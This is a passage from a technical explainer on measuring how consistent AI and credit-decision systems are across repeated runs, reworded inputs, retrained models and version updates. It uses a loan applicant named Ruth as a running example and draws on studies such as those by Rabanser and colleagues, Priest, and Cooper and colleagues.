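Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn such counts into a score called outcome consistency. If a share $\hat p_t$ of the runs of case $t$ has one of two possible outcomes, then over $N$ cases

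$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

A case scores 1 if every run agrees and 0 if the runs split evenly. Four approvals in five runs give $(2\times 0.8-1)^2=0.36$, and three in five give 0.04. The score is a rescaling of $a=\hat p^2+(1-\hat p)^2$, the chance that two runs picked at random from the record agree, because $(2\hat p-1)^2=2a-1$. With four approvals in five, two random picks agree 68% of the time, and $2\times 0.68-1=0.36$. Ruth's bank has three possible outcomes, so it would have to count "refused" against "not refused", or report $a$ directly.

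The same average can describe very different situations. A score of 0.8 could mean that every applicant has about a 5% chance of getting a decision that differs from their usual one, or that 80% of applicants always get the same decision while the other 20% are equally likely to get either decision. Someone who has to explain an individual refusal needs to know which is true.

### How many runs are enough

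Five runs per case is common, but too few to show that a decision is stable. Suppose the model refuses Ruth in 90% of runs and refers her file for review in the other 10%. The chance that all five runs end in refusal is $0.9^5$, or 59%, so more often than not the bank would conclude that her refusal was certain. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one referral, the bank needs 29 runs, the smallest $n$ for which $0.9^n$ is below 0.05.

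| Share of runs with the less common decision | Chance that five runs all agree | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing both decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 9 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

After five identical results, the bank can be 95% confident only that the decision flips in no more than 45% of runs. After 29, that limit falls to about 10%. All these figures assume that the runs are independent, which is another reason to spread them out.

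Whether 29 runs are worth paying for depends on what the bank wants to know. It learns more about how often its system contradicts itself across all applicants by running 1,000 files twice than by running ten files 200 times. But two runs of Ruth's file give it very little information about her case. A sensible plan is to run a large sample of files a few times each, and then to run 29 or more times any file that has received different decisions, lies close to a threshold or is the subject of a complaint.

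Using few runs per case also inflates outcome consistency. A system that decides by tossing a fair coin should score 0, but with five runs per case it scores 0.2 on average, because five tosses cannot split evenly, and in three cases out of eight they split four to one or all land the same way. In general, if the true score is $C$, five runs give $C+(1-C)/5$ on average.

### Results for AI agents

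Rabanser and colleagues applied their score to agents, systems that use a model and tools such as a web browser or a database to carry out a task in several steps. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general research tasks that involve web pages, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. Of its 50 airline tasks, 24 contained errors, so the team used only the other 26. Each agent attempted each task five times.

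The team set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, so any variation in those models came from sources such as rounding and server load. That setting wasn't available for models that reason at length before answering, so they ran on their defaults, and their scores may also reflect random sampling.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. Over the 24 months the models span, accuracy rose steadily, but a combined reliability score, which also covers robustness and the agents' ability to predict their own failures, improved only a little.

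On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online dashboard, outcome consistency averaged over both benchmarks ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. After correcting for the inflation from using five runs, this means that two new attempts at a typical task would both succeed or both fail about 72% of the time for the least consistent agent and 92% for the most consistent. Scores in the first version of the paper were lower because its formula mistakenly gave zero to every task on which the five runs did not all have the same outcome, so four successes in five scored the same as three.

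In late November 2026 the newest models on the dashboard were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but their reliability had improved less. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that the model succeeded in 79.5% of its runs, with an outcome consistency of 0.829. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 60.3% and 0.795 for GPT-5.2. With only 26 tasks, the gain in consistency is not much more than would result from one task going from four successes in five runs to five. Consistency differed more between kinds of task. Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* puts the model's combined consistency, which also counts its sequence of actions and its costs, at 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on the more open-ended GAIA.

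Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more from run to run. A simpler reason may be part of the explanation: the consistency score counts any repeated outcome, including failure. The dashboard's least accurate agent succeeded in 16.7% of runs but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than most of the others. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a consistency of 0.761 and an accuracy of 20.5% for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. It mostly failed the same tasks every time. Two different failures also count as the same outcome, so an agent that refunds too much in one run and nothing in the next can still get a perfect consistency score.

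Pinhanez and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about size, that inconsistency is mostly a problem of small models. In their tests, Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 98% of questions at a temperature of 0.3 and on 94% at 1.0, far ahead of the small models. But their models only had to give the letter of an answer, and their small models were much smaller than most of those Rabanser and colleagues tested. An agent makes dozens of choices in a row, and each can change the rest of the run. The earlier results from lending and recruitment fit this explanation, since newer models that made a single judgement on each file seldom changed it. A bank can't infer its system's stability from the model's size, so it should test the whole process, including any searches and intermediate steps.

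### Repeatable and wrong

A perfect result on these tests would not show that the decisions are right. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics about genes and asked them to select genes by stated rules, such as all those below a certain error rate. A standard statistical program had already produced the reference answer. Each model did each task ten times.

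Each model gave nearly identical lists across runs, but the lists often didn't match the reference. Riasat measured the match by dividing the number of genes that two lists share by the number that appear in either, so 1 means identical lists and 0 means no overlap. On a task that asked for the top 20 genes among borderline cases, all three models scored 1.00 when she compared each model's runs with one another. Compared with the reference, Gemini scored 1.00, GPT-5.2 scored 0.14 and Claude scored 0. On another ranking task, Claude listed 20 gene names per run that were not in the table at all. These results come from one dataset, and the reference was a program's output rather than a biological fact, but picking rows from a table by a stated rule leaves little room for disagreement.

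Stable errors also occur in simpler tests. Llama 3.3 70B gave the same wrong answer at least nine times out of ten on 18% of the general-knowledge questions that Pinhanez and colleagues asked. Repeating those questions more times would only have made the wrong answers look more reliable.

Riasat needed the reference to find the wrong selections, and a lender has no equivalent for the applicants it refuses. But she found the invented genes using only the input table, and a lender can similarly check that every payment, debt or date the model relies on appears in the loan file.

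## Testing near-identical cases

A language model that refuses Ruth in all 29 runs might have referred her file for review if she had worded her covering note differently. Repeating the identical file can't reveal this, so the bank has to change something that should not matter and see whether the decision changes. Conventional credit models need the same test, even though they always give the same result for the same file.

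### Why small changes flip decisions

Let $f(x)$ be the score for a file $x$ and $t$ the threshold. Changing the file to $x'$ can flip the decision only if the score moves at least as far as its distance from the threshold:

$$|f(x')-f(x)|\ \ge\ |f(x)-t|$$

If Ruth's score fell by 0.01, her refusal would become a referral, but someone who scores 0.70 would still be refused unless their score fell by more than 0.15.

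A small change in an input can also cause a large change in the score. The smoothness bound limits this for some models, but a credit model may contain a rule that starts at an income of £30,005. An extra £10 could then shift the score of an applicant on £30,000 by 0.2.

Steep scores first became well known in image classifiers. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such images adversarial examples. They exist partly because tiny changes add up. If a score is a weighted sum of 100,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01, moving every pixel by 0.001 in the same direction moves the score by 1. But somebody has to search for an adversarial example, and Ruth did not choose her words to trick the model, so the bank also needs to know how often ordinary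 differences flip decisions.

When a language model chooses between answers, the top answer's lead over the runner-up corresponds to the distance from the threshold. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 4,200 French questions with accents and apostrophes removed or typing errors added. With up to about a tenth of the words altered, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Correct answers that turned wrong were concentrated in the quarter of questions where the original lead was smallest. One model correctly divided 30,000 by 10 twice when a few accents were missing, but chose a wrong answer when more were.

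Irrelevant text can also push many cases in the same direction. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) studied models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. It found that adding irrelevant text changes the lead of "yes" over "no" from $m_0$ to roughly $am_0+b$. With invented values of $a=0.8$ and $b=-0.4$, every "yes" with a lead below 0.5 becomes a "no". Cases with a larger lead stay "yes", but their lead shrinks.

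Testing only borderline cases would take less work but would miss some inconsistencies, because clear cases can flip too. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models whether legal and business requirements could be checked by a fixed procedure or needed judgement. He then put each requirement into neutral templates that kept its meaning. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 44% of the requirements that had divided the models and on 7% of those that had not. Llama 3.1 showed no such pattern, contradicting itself on 20% and 27% respectively. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested how eleven models responded when users objected to an answer. Objections had several times more effect on cases near a model's decision boundary, but cases on which the model had been certain still contributed about half of the total effect where it was greatest. An objection puts more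 pressure on a model than a change of wording does, so that share may not apply to covering notes.

When a prompt asks for "approve, refer or refuse", the answer may also depend partly on the order of those options. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to each of four positions in about 14,000 English exam questions. In one setting, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. For GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, the gap between the best and worst positions averaged about 4.5 points over four ways of prompting. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for most models in English, but GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese. These figures compare total accuracy, so they miss changes in individual answers that cancel out. *Bits or permutations?* (2026)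 reports a suggestion by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka that order matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three choices. That would make order effects another case in which the model's first choice has only a small lead.

### Designing the test

The bank starts from its list of differences that must not affect a decision, drawn up in advance so that it can't excuse a flip afterwards. Some entries need thought. Priest put the organisation of a complaint, such as whether it told events in order, in a category between style and content, and a muddled account is harder to assess. Style can also carry information. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that language models changed treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when only gender or writing style changed, but also warns that some styles may hide or play down clinical facts. "I think I may have paid late once" is a weaker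 statement than "I paid late once", so the bank should not list them as equivalent.

Next, the bank generates variants. For a conventional model, it can change numbers by amounts it considers meaningless, such as £10 of income. For a language model, it can reorder the options, add typing errors, insert the text into fixed templates or have another model rewrite it. Templates can't accidentally change a payment date, but they cover few of the ways people write. A rewriting model produces more natural variety but makes more mistakes.

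Using only one method to write the variants can give a false result. When a language model wrote them, GPT-4o contradicted itself on 15% of Rhodes's disputed requirements and 8% of the clear ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. With templates, the difference was large (44% against 7%). Claude Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, with a clear difference on the model-written variants (25% against 8%) and little difference on the templates (13% against 10%).

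The bank then checks that each rewrite kept the original facts. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) dropped any rewrite that either of two model judges objected to. The authors also read 50 of the 262 that passed and found no change of meaning. Whoever checks the rewrites should not see the decisions. If the bank checks only the rewrites that flipped the decision and discards the faulty ones, it removes flips from its count but keeps equally faulty rewrites that did not flip the decision, so its system looks more consistent than it is.

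A model that approves everyone, like the small one Han tested, would pass all of these checks. The test therefore needs a positive control, a change that *should* affect the outcome. The bank could delete Ruth's late payment and check that her estimated risk falls, or add three more and check that it rises. The test should include small changes as well as large ones, because a model that responds to a bankruptcy may not respond to a late payment.

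Finally, the bank compares the flip rate between variants with the rate from plain repetition. Suppose a model refuses Ruth in a share $p_1$ of runs with one wording and $p_2$ with another. One run of each gives different decisions with probability $p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)$. Two runs of the same wording differ with probability $2p_1(1-p_1)$ or $2p_2(1-p_2)$, depending on the wording, and the average of these is $p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)$. Subtracting gives

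$$p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)-\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]=(p_1-p_2)^2$$

If the model refuses the first wording in 90% of runs and the second in 70%, the second wording triples Ruth's chance of avoiding a refusal, from 10% to 30%. Yet the decision flips in 34% of comparisons between the two wordings, only four points more than the 30% average for repeated runs of the same wording. A bank that can afford it should therefore run each version many times and compare the refusal rates directly. With a conventional model, repeated runs never flip, so every flip comes from the change.

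### Consumer complaints in 36 styles

Priest's study of financial complaints is the fullest example of such a test. He took the complaints from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's public database. He explored 2,000 complaints, registered his main predictions, and then tested them once on 1,000 new complaints. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in all 36 styles, producing 72,000 texts for the final test. Each model then decided the complaints it had rewritten. A third system, TypeSafe's Jev, decided both sets of rewrites. Instead of writing text, Jev returns a probability for each of the three outcomes (no action, a non-monetary action or money).

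| System | Pairs of versions with different decisions about money | Complaints whose 36 versions did not all agree about money | Response to facts, as a multiple of the largest average style gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% | 387 |
| Jev | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% | 75 |

Jev has ranges because Priest set its threshold twice, so that it would award money as often as each of the other two systems.

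The decision varied with the wording in only a minority of complaints. For about 85% of complaints, GPT-4o-mini made the same decision about money in all 36 versions. For the rest, two versions picked at random received different decisions about 26% of the time, roughly what happens when five or six of the 36 receive a different decision from the others.

Complaints written in a style that suggested an older, college-educated or better-off writer got slightly more generous outcomes on average. The gaps between groups in the share receiving money were small, at most 0.5 percentage points in the final test and 0.84 points across all 3,000 complaints. Individual decisions can still flip often when these gaps are small, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. If writing formally gets one complainant money but loses it for another, the average for formal writers stays the same. A fairness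 audit that compared only group averages would therefore have missed most of the instability.

The last column of the table comes from the positive control, in which GPT-4o-mini edited 200 complaints to blame either the bank or the writer. GPT-4o-mini's rate of awarding money differed by 91.5 percentage points between these two versions. The systems' decisions clearly depended on the content of the complaints. But the multiples of 49 to 387 compare the effect of facts with an *average* style gap, which is small partly because individual changes in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5-mini has by far the highest multiple but also the highest rate of disagreement between differently styled versions, so a high multiple gives an individual complainant little assurance. The control's edits were also large, and they changed style as well as facts, since blaming the writer made the complaints sound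 less confident.

To separate the sources of variation, Priest measured how far Jev's probabilities moved under different changes. For two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ he used the total variation distance, $\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|$. A distance of 0.09 means that nine percentage points of probability have moved from some outcomes to others. The average distance was

- 0.021 when Jev scored the same text twice
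- 0.058 when the three options appeared in reverse order
- 0.091 between two rewrites in the same style, one by each rewriting model
- 0.092 between rewrites in different styles, again one by each model

Rewording moved the probabilities over four times as far as repetition did, and it moved them about as far whether or not the two versions imitated the same kind of person. When the options were listed in six different orders, the chosen outcome changed at least once for 15% of texts.

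After seeing the main results, Priest added an analysis that split up the variation in Jev's probability of awarding money to a given complaint. Effects of the imitated person that appeared in both sets of rewrites accounted for 1.6%. The choice of rewriting model accounted for 47%, option order and noise for 12%, and nearly all of the remaining 39% was specific to a single style as one model wrote it. That 39% is probably mostly wording, but it could include reactions to a style that only one of the models conveyed. A bank that uses a single rewriting model can't detect the 47%, because that model shifts the probability for all versions of a complaint together.

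The study can't show how many of the flipped decisions about money would have occurred without any rewording. When Jev scored the same text again, its preferred outcome changed 2.5% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini changed 2.8% of its decisions in a later rerun. These figures count any change among the three outcomes, but the 2.6% to 6.3% range counts only changes that involve money, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The distances are better evidence that rewording has an effect beyond that of repeating the same text, but they cover only Jev.

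### What the remedies achieved

Priest also tried to remove the effect of style. GPT-4o-mini rewrote all 36 versions of 500 complaints in one plain, polite style before any system decided them. This cut GPT-4o-mini's own education gap by 94% and its gap between richer and poorer styles by 87%, while its response to facts stayed almost the same. With Jev, however, the age and education gaps reversed and were about as large as before. A bank that adopts this remedy has to test it with each model it uses.

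The standard style did not make individual decisions detectably steadier. GPT-4o-mini's score on a measure of how much outcomes for the same complaint differed fell from 0.147 to 0.138, which could be chance, and Jev's did not improve. This is probably because the 36 versions of a complaint still differed slightly after being rewritten in the standard style, so a case near the threshold could still fall on either side.

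Averaging helped more with scores than with decisions. When Priest rewrote each complaint in three standard styles and averaged the outcomes, the variation fell by 18% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for Jev, partly because an average of three results tends to vary less than a single result. But complainants receive a decision rather than an average. A majority vote over the three styles reduced disagreement about money only from 4.1% to 3.6% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev, at three times the cost. Averaging Jev's probabilities over all six option orders also reduced disagreement only slightly, from 3.3% to 3.2% in one set of rewrites.

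Standardising also made complaints calmer and more formal, which can hide distress that may show a customer needs help. Priest recommends using the standardised text only as input to the automated decision and keeping the original for the record and for human review.

### Rewording with newer models

Newer models can be much steadier under rewording, at least on some tasks. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 medical dilemmas with two defensible options each, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. They reworded one ethically important phrase at a time, changing between 20% and 100% of its words. As a positive control, they reversed the phrase's meaning so that, for example, a patient who had wanted one treatment now preferred the other. They ran each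 model ten times on each version at a temperature of 1.

A flip here was a run in which the model departed from its usual decision on the original text. Repeating the same text produced flips in 3% of runs. Rewording it produced flips in fewer than 9% on average at every level of change, and reversing its meaning produced far more. The difference between rewording and repetition was not statistically significant. But Chandak and colleagues used a test that compares ranks, so a few dilemmas that flipped often would barely affect the result, and those are the ones that matter to a patient. The researchers also changed single phrases, which is less demanding than rewriting a whole complaint.

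The results for AI agents are less reassuring. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task's instructions five times and found that sensitivity to wording still varied widely among the 15 agents, with modest improvement in the newest. They measured sensitivity by dividing accuracy after rewording by accuracy before it, capping the result at 1. If an agent fails ten tasks it had solved before the rewording and solves ten it had failed, it gets a perfect score, so this measure can miss flips completely.

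### Flawed rewrites and flawed scoring

A flip counts against the model only if the two versions were equivalent. If a rewrite turns "one late payment" into "late payments", a harsher decision may be correct. The bank can give both texts to an experienced loan officer who doesn't know the outcomes and ask whether any difference between the texts could reasonably change the decision. If the officer says yes, the pair belongs with the positive controls.

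The scoring can also be at fault, even when the wording is sound. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions under 12 differently worded templates. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's open model Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under a rigid scoring method based on the probabilities the model assigned to the listed answers. When another language model judged whether each answer was right, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. A bank would make the same mistake if its software recognised "refuse" but not "I would decline this application".

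Even with better scoring, some answers still changed between right and wrong depending on the template. People marked the answers to 300 of the questions, and only 73% of those questions got the same mark, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. Overall accuracy was steady because the changes largely cancelled out.

Faulty rewrites explain few of the flips in the studies that counted them. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about medical images, and attributed 10 of 114 flips to rewrites that changed the clinical question or reversed its sense. In *PSF-Med* (2026), flip rates differed by a factor of 11 between medical models even after a filter had removed rewrites that changed the meaning. Rewordings close to a negation caused the most flips. They deserve the closest check because a rewriting model can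 easily change their meaning by mistake.

Checking the rewrites is itself uncertain. Priest's two auditors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, caught 99% and 98% of the deliberate changes to facts, which were obvious. They rarely agreed on which ordinary rewrites were faulty. At least one of them flagged 13.2%, but both flagged only 1.8%. Whether a claim has become slightly more certain is a matter of judgement.

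Until people have settled the doubtful cases, the bank can report the flip rate twice, once for all rewrites and once for those that no auditor flagged. In the complaints that Priest audited, the two rates were 5.0% and 4.7% for GPT-4o-mini, so faulty rewrites can't explain most of its flips. For Jev they were 3.3% and 3.0%, but the sample was too small to rule out that removing the flagged rewrites would cut the rate by almost half.

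## Comparing retrained and updated models

Resubmitting Ruth's file or rewording her covering note tests only the model that the bank uses now. With a different random seed or slightly different records, training might have produced an equally accurate model that approved her. And when the bank replaces its model, the new one may make a different decision. To find out how much either matters, the bank has to compare models.

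### Why the data leave the model undetermined

Accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show who gets the wrong decisions. Suppose two models each decide 900 of 1,000 files correctly, an accuracy of 90%, and the only outcomes are approval and refusal. The models agree on every file if they make the same 100 mistakes, but they disagree on 200 files if they have no mistakes in common.

Equally accurate models exist partly because training involves many choices with no single right answer. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) lists data preparation, model type, training settings, the stopping rule and the random seed.

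Chance also partly determines which records a model is trained on. Suppose a simple model looks up the three past borrowers most like Ruth and refuses her if at least two of them failed to repay. Two did, so it refuses her. If the bank deletes one of those two records, the fourth most similar borrower, who repaid, joins the group. Now only one of the three failed to repay, so the model approves Ruth. Nearly everyone else gets the same decision as before, so the model's accuracy barely changes. In 2021 Emily Black and Matt Fredrikson named this effect leave-one-out unfairness and also found it in neural networks.

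In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to the wider problem, which he called the Rashomon effect. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give coherent but incompatible accounts of the same event. Even simple models can have this problem. There are 142,506 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a formula, and it would be surprising if only one of the resulting formulas fitted the data well.

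The Rashomon set contains all the models that perform about as well as the best one. Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, count a model $f$ as a member if

$$L(f)-L_{\min}\le\epsilon$$

Here $L(f)$ is the average error of model $f$, $L_{\min}$ is the lowest average error of any model under consideration, and $\epsilon$ is a chosen tolerance. If the best model gets 10% of cases wrong and the tolerance is one percentage point, every model with an error of 11% or less is in the set.

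In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Charles Marx and colleagues proposed two ways to count the people affected when competing models disagree. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model contradicts the chosen model. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose outcome would change if the bank switched to one competing model. If three competing models each contradict the bank's model on a different four of 100 applicants, ambiguity is 12% and discrepancy is 4%. Ruth would care about ambiguity, because it counts everyone who could have had a different result.

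Alexander D'Amour and colleagues later called the same gap underspecification, meaning that the data and the training procedure together do not determine a single model. They stressed that models that perform equally well on familiar data can behave differently under new conditions. A bank could face this problem when it starts lending to students, because its past records gave it no reason to prefer the model that works well for them.

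Nobody can list the whole Rashomon set for a complicated type of model. According to Heilmann and colleagues, the usual approach is to retrain from different random starting values, discard any model that falls outside the tolerance, and repeat until enough models remain. Such a sample can prove that a decision depends on the choice of model, but it can't rule this out, because the bank may not have trained the model that would have approved Ruth.

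### Training 101 models

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure how often models from the same training process agree about a person. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside some files for testing.
2. From the remaining $n$ records, draw $n$ at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some records come up several times and others not at all.
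3. Train a model on the records drawn.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, typically until there are 101 models, and run every model on every test file.

Suppose that $B_0$ of the $B$ models approve a file and $B_1$ refuse it. There are $B(B-1)$ ways to pick one model and then a different one, and in $2B_0B_1$ of them the two disagree. The estimated self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same process agree on the case, is therefore

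$$\widehat{SC}=1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

If Ruth's file splits the models 51 to 50, the result is $1-5100/10100$, or 0.495. If 90 refuse her and 11 approve, it is $1-1980/10100$, or 0.80. The minimum is slightly below one half because no model is paired with itself. For the same reason, using few models doesn't inflate the estimate on average, whereas using few repeated runs did inflate the outcome consistency score. With three possible outcomes, the bank can count the agreeing pairs directly, and the minimum falls to about a third.

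Cooper and colleagues applied this to random forests, models that combine the votes of many decision trees, using COMPAS, a dataset that researchers use to test predictions of whether defendants will reoffend. About half of the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, it was close to 0.5, which means that the models split almost evenly and the prediction from any one of them would be close to random.

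An ordinary fairness audit would probably have missed this, because average error rates and self-consistency both differed relatively little between racial groups. Predictions were more consistent on Old Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, where most people had self-consistency scores above 0.9. But men's predictions there varied more than women's.

Unlike the Rashomon set, the procedure keeps every model that training produces, including any that turn out less accurate, and measures how often they agree. Ambiguity leaves out the less accurate models but counts a person as affected even if only one competing model in a thousand disagrees. The amount of disagreement also depends on what varies between training runs. A resampled training set contains on average only about 63% of the distinct records, so the models are trained on noticeably different data. A bank that retrains on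 all its records and changes only the random seed, as Lockfisch and colleagues did with medical images, would probably find less disagreement.

A self-consistency of 0.495 would undermine the bank's letter to Ruth. The letter may correctly describe how one model used her late payment, but 50 of the 101 models approved her with the same late payment on file. Cooper and colleagues also use the votes to determine when a system should abstain, which is a remedy rather than a test.

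### Shared models and forecasts

In federated learning, several banks may train one model together without exchanging their customers' records. A model can be among the best on average but clearly worse for one bank's customers. Heilmann and colleagues therefore define the Rashomon set in three ways: by average performance across all participants, by the share of participants for whom a model is good enough, and separately for each participant. They also say that an applicant should be told if equally valid models would decide her case differently, because the result then depends on an arbitrary choice of model as well as the evidence, which gives her better grounds to contest it.

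In October 2026 Albini and colleagues extended the idea to forecasts over several dates. Suppose a shop's bank balance is £11,000 in each of three months, and four models make these forecasts in advance:

| Model | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| B | £12,000 | £12,000 | £12,000 |
| C | £10,000 | £12,000 | £10,000 |
| D | £12,000 | £10,000 | £12,000 |

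Every model is wrong by £1,000 every month, so they are equally accurate. A and B differ by £2,000 each month, and so do C and D. But A and B both forecast a steady balance, whereas C forecasts a rise when D forecasts a fall. A lender that offers overdrafts to shops with rising balances would make opposite decisions depending on whether it used C or D, and comparing the forecasts one month at a time would not reveal this.

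Albini and colleagues also prove that two models with low average error can still differ widely on a single forecast. If the average squared error over 100 forecasts is 1, one forecast can be wrong by 10 if the other 99 are exact. A second model with the same average error could be wrong by 10 in the other direction, so the two would differ by 20 on that forecast. For a given average squared error, the largest possible difference grows with the square root of the number of forecasts.

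In experiments with 19 types of neural network and 11 public datasets, models with nearly the best accuracy often forecast changes in opposite directions. How much the models disagreed about the path of a forecast was largely unrelated to how much they disagreed at individual dates. A bank should therefore compare its models on the part of the forecast its decision uses. For example, if it bases lending on the direction of a forecast, it should count how often the models disagree about direction.

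### When a new version replaces the old one

A bank can train 101 credit models, but it can't retrain a large language model that it rents. It can still compare the versions that the provider releases, and it should also compare successive versions of its own models.

Mahdi Milani Fard and colleagues studied such comparisons in 2016 under the name of churn, the share of cases whose decision changes between versions. Measuring churn doesn't require knowing which decisions are right. If the bank does know, it can separate the improvements from the damage. Suppose it tests two versions on 1,000 past loans, again with only two outcomes:

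| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 770 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 150 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. Churn is 8%, because 80 decisions changed, and 30 of those changes replaced a correct decision with a wrong one. With two outcomes, churn $C$ is the share of fixed cases plus the share of broken ones, while the gain in accuracy $\Delta$ is the first minus the second. The share of broken cases is therefore

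$$\frac{C-\Delta}{2}$$

which gives (8% − 2%)/2, or 3%. The same gain in accuracy would have needed a churn of only 2% if the new version had broken nothing.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call the broken cases negative flips and measure them as a share of the cases the old model got right, which here is 30 out of 800, or 3.75%. In one of their examples, a teacher named Judy teaches five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. Qwen2.5 gave her correct weekly income, $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, gave $2,925, the result of counting the weekday classes once instead of five times.

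On one programming benchmark, five updated versions of small open models each failed 10 to 17 tasks that the older version had solved. The older versions had each solved at most 125 tasks, so every update lost at least 8% of the tasks solved before. These models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without an extended reasoning phase, so the rates may not apply to the leading models.

Updated commercial models also get some cases wrong that earlier versions got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared human grades of how well passages answered search queries with grades from successive versions of four model families, keeping the prompts the same and the temperature at zero. On the two sets of queries, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grade in 54.1% and 62.0% of cases, up from 46.8% and 58.8% for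 version 3.1, but it got wrong 5.7% of the cases that version 3.1 had graded correctly. Llama 3.1 was far more accurate than Llama 3, but it got wrong 6.7% of the cases that Llama 3 had graded correctly.

The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. With a prompt that asked directly for a grade, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement on the first set from 55.8% to 35.6%. With a prompt that had the model check the passage against a list of questions, agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. A bank can't assume that a prompt it tested on one version will work as well on the next, even if the new version is generally more capable.

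To check whether chance variation between runs explained the changes, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab ran Gemini models three times on the first set of queries. Total agreement with the assessors had a standard deviation below 0.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that the changes in total accuracy weren't due to chance, but weaker evidence for the 5.7% figure, since individual grades can switch between runs while the total stays the same. A stricter check would count how many correct grades the old version loses on a second run and compare that with the loss after the update.

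Model updates are most likely to disrupt requirements that the prompt leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tracked how well GPT-4o and Llama 3 met individual requirements, such as making an answer easy to skim, as the models were updated. Performance held steady or improved in most cases but got worse in 22.9%. When the prompt did not state a requirement, performance on it fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text. The bank's current model may happen not to refuse people over a single late payment. If the bank wants that to continue, it should write the rule into the prompt.

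### Noticing an update

A provider can change the model behind a general name without the customer doing anything. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab cite Pozzobon and colleagues, who found that updates to a commercial service for scoring toxic language changed earlier results and the ranking of the models being evaluated.

Version pinning reduces this risk. The bank names a specific, dated version in every request instead of a general name that points to whichever version is current. It should also store the version with each decision, because otherwise it can't later rerun Ruth's file on the model that refused her. Pinning gives the bank time to test a replacement before using it, but it doesn't stop run-to-run variation, and it works only as long as the provider keeps the old version available.

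The bank can detect both announced and silent updates with a frozen test set, a collection of files that it saves once and never changes. The files include everything the model receives, such as credit reports and search results, and the bank keeps them out of training. It runs the set before adopting a new version and at regular intervals. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab did something similar for the prompt that used a list of questions. They had the earliest version in each model family generate the questions, then used the same questions with every later version.

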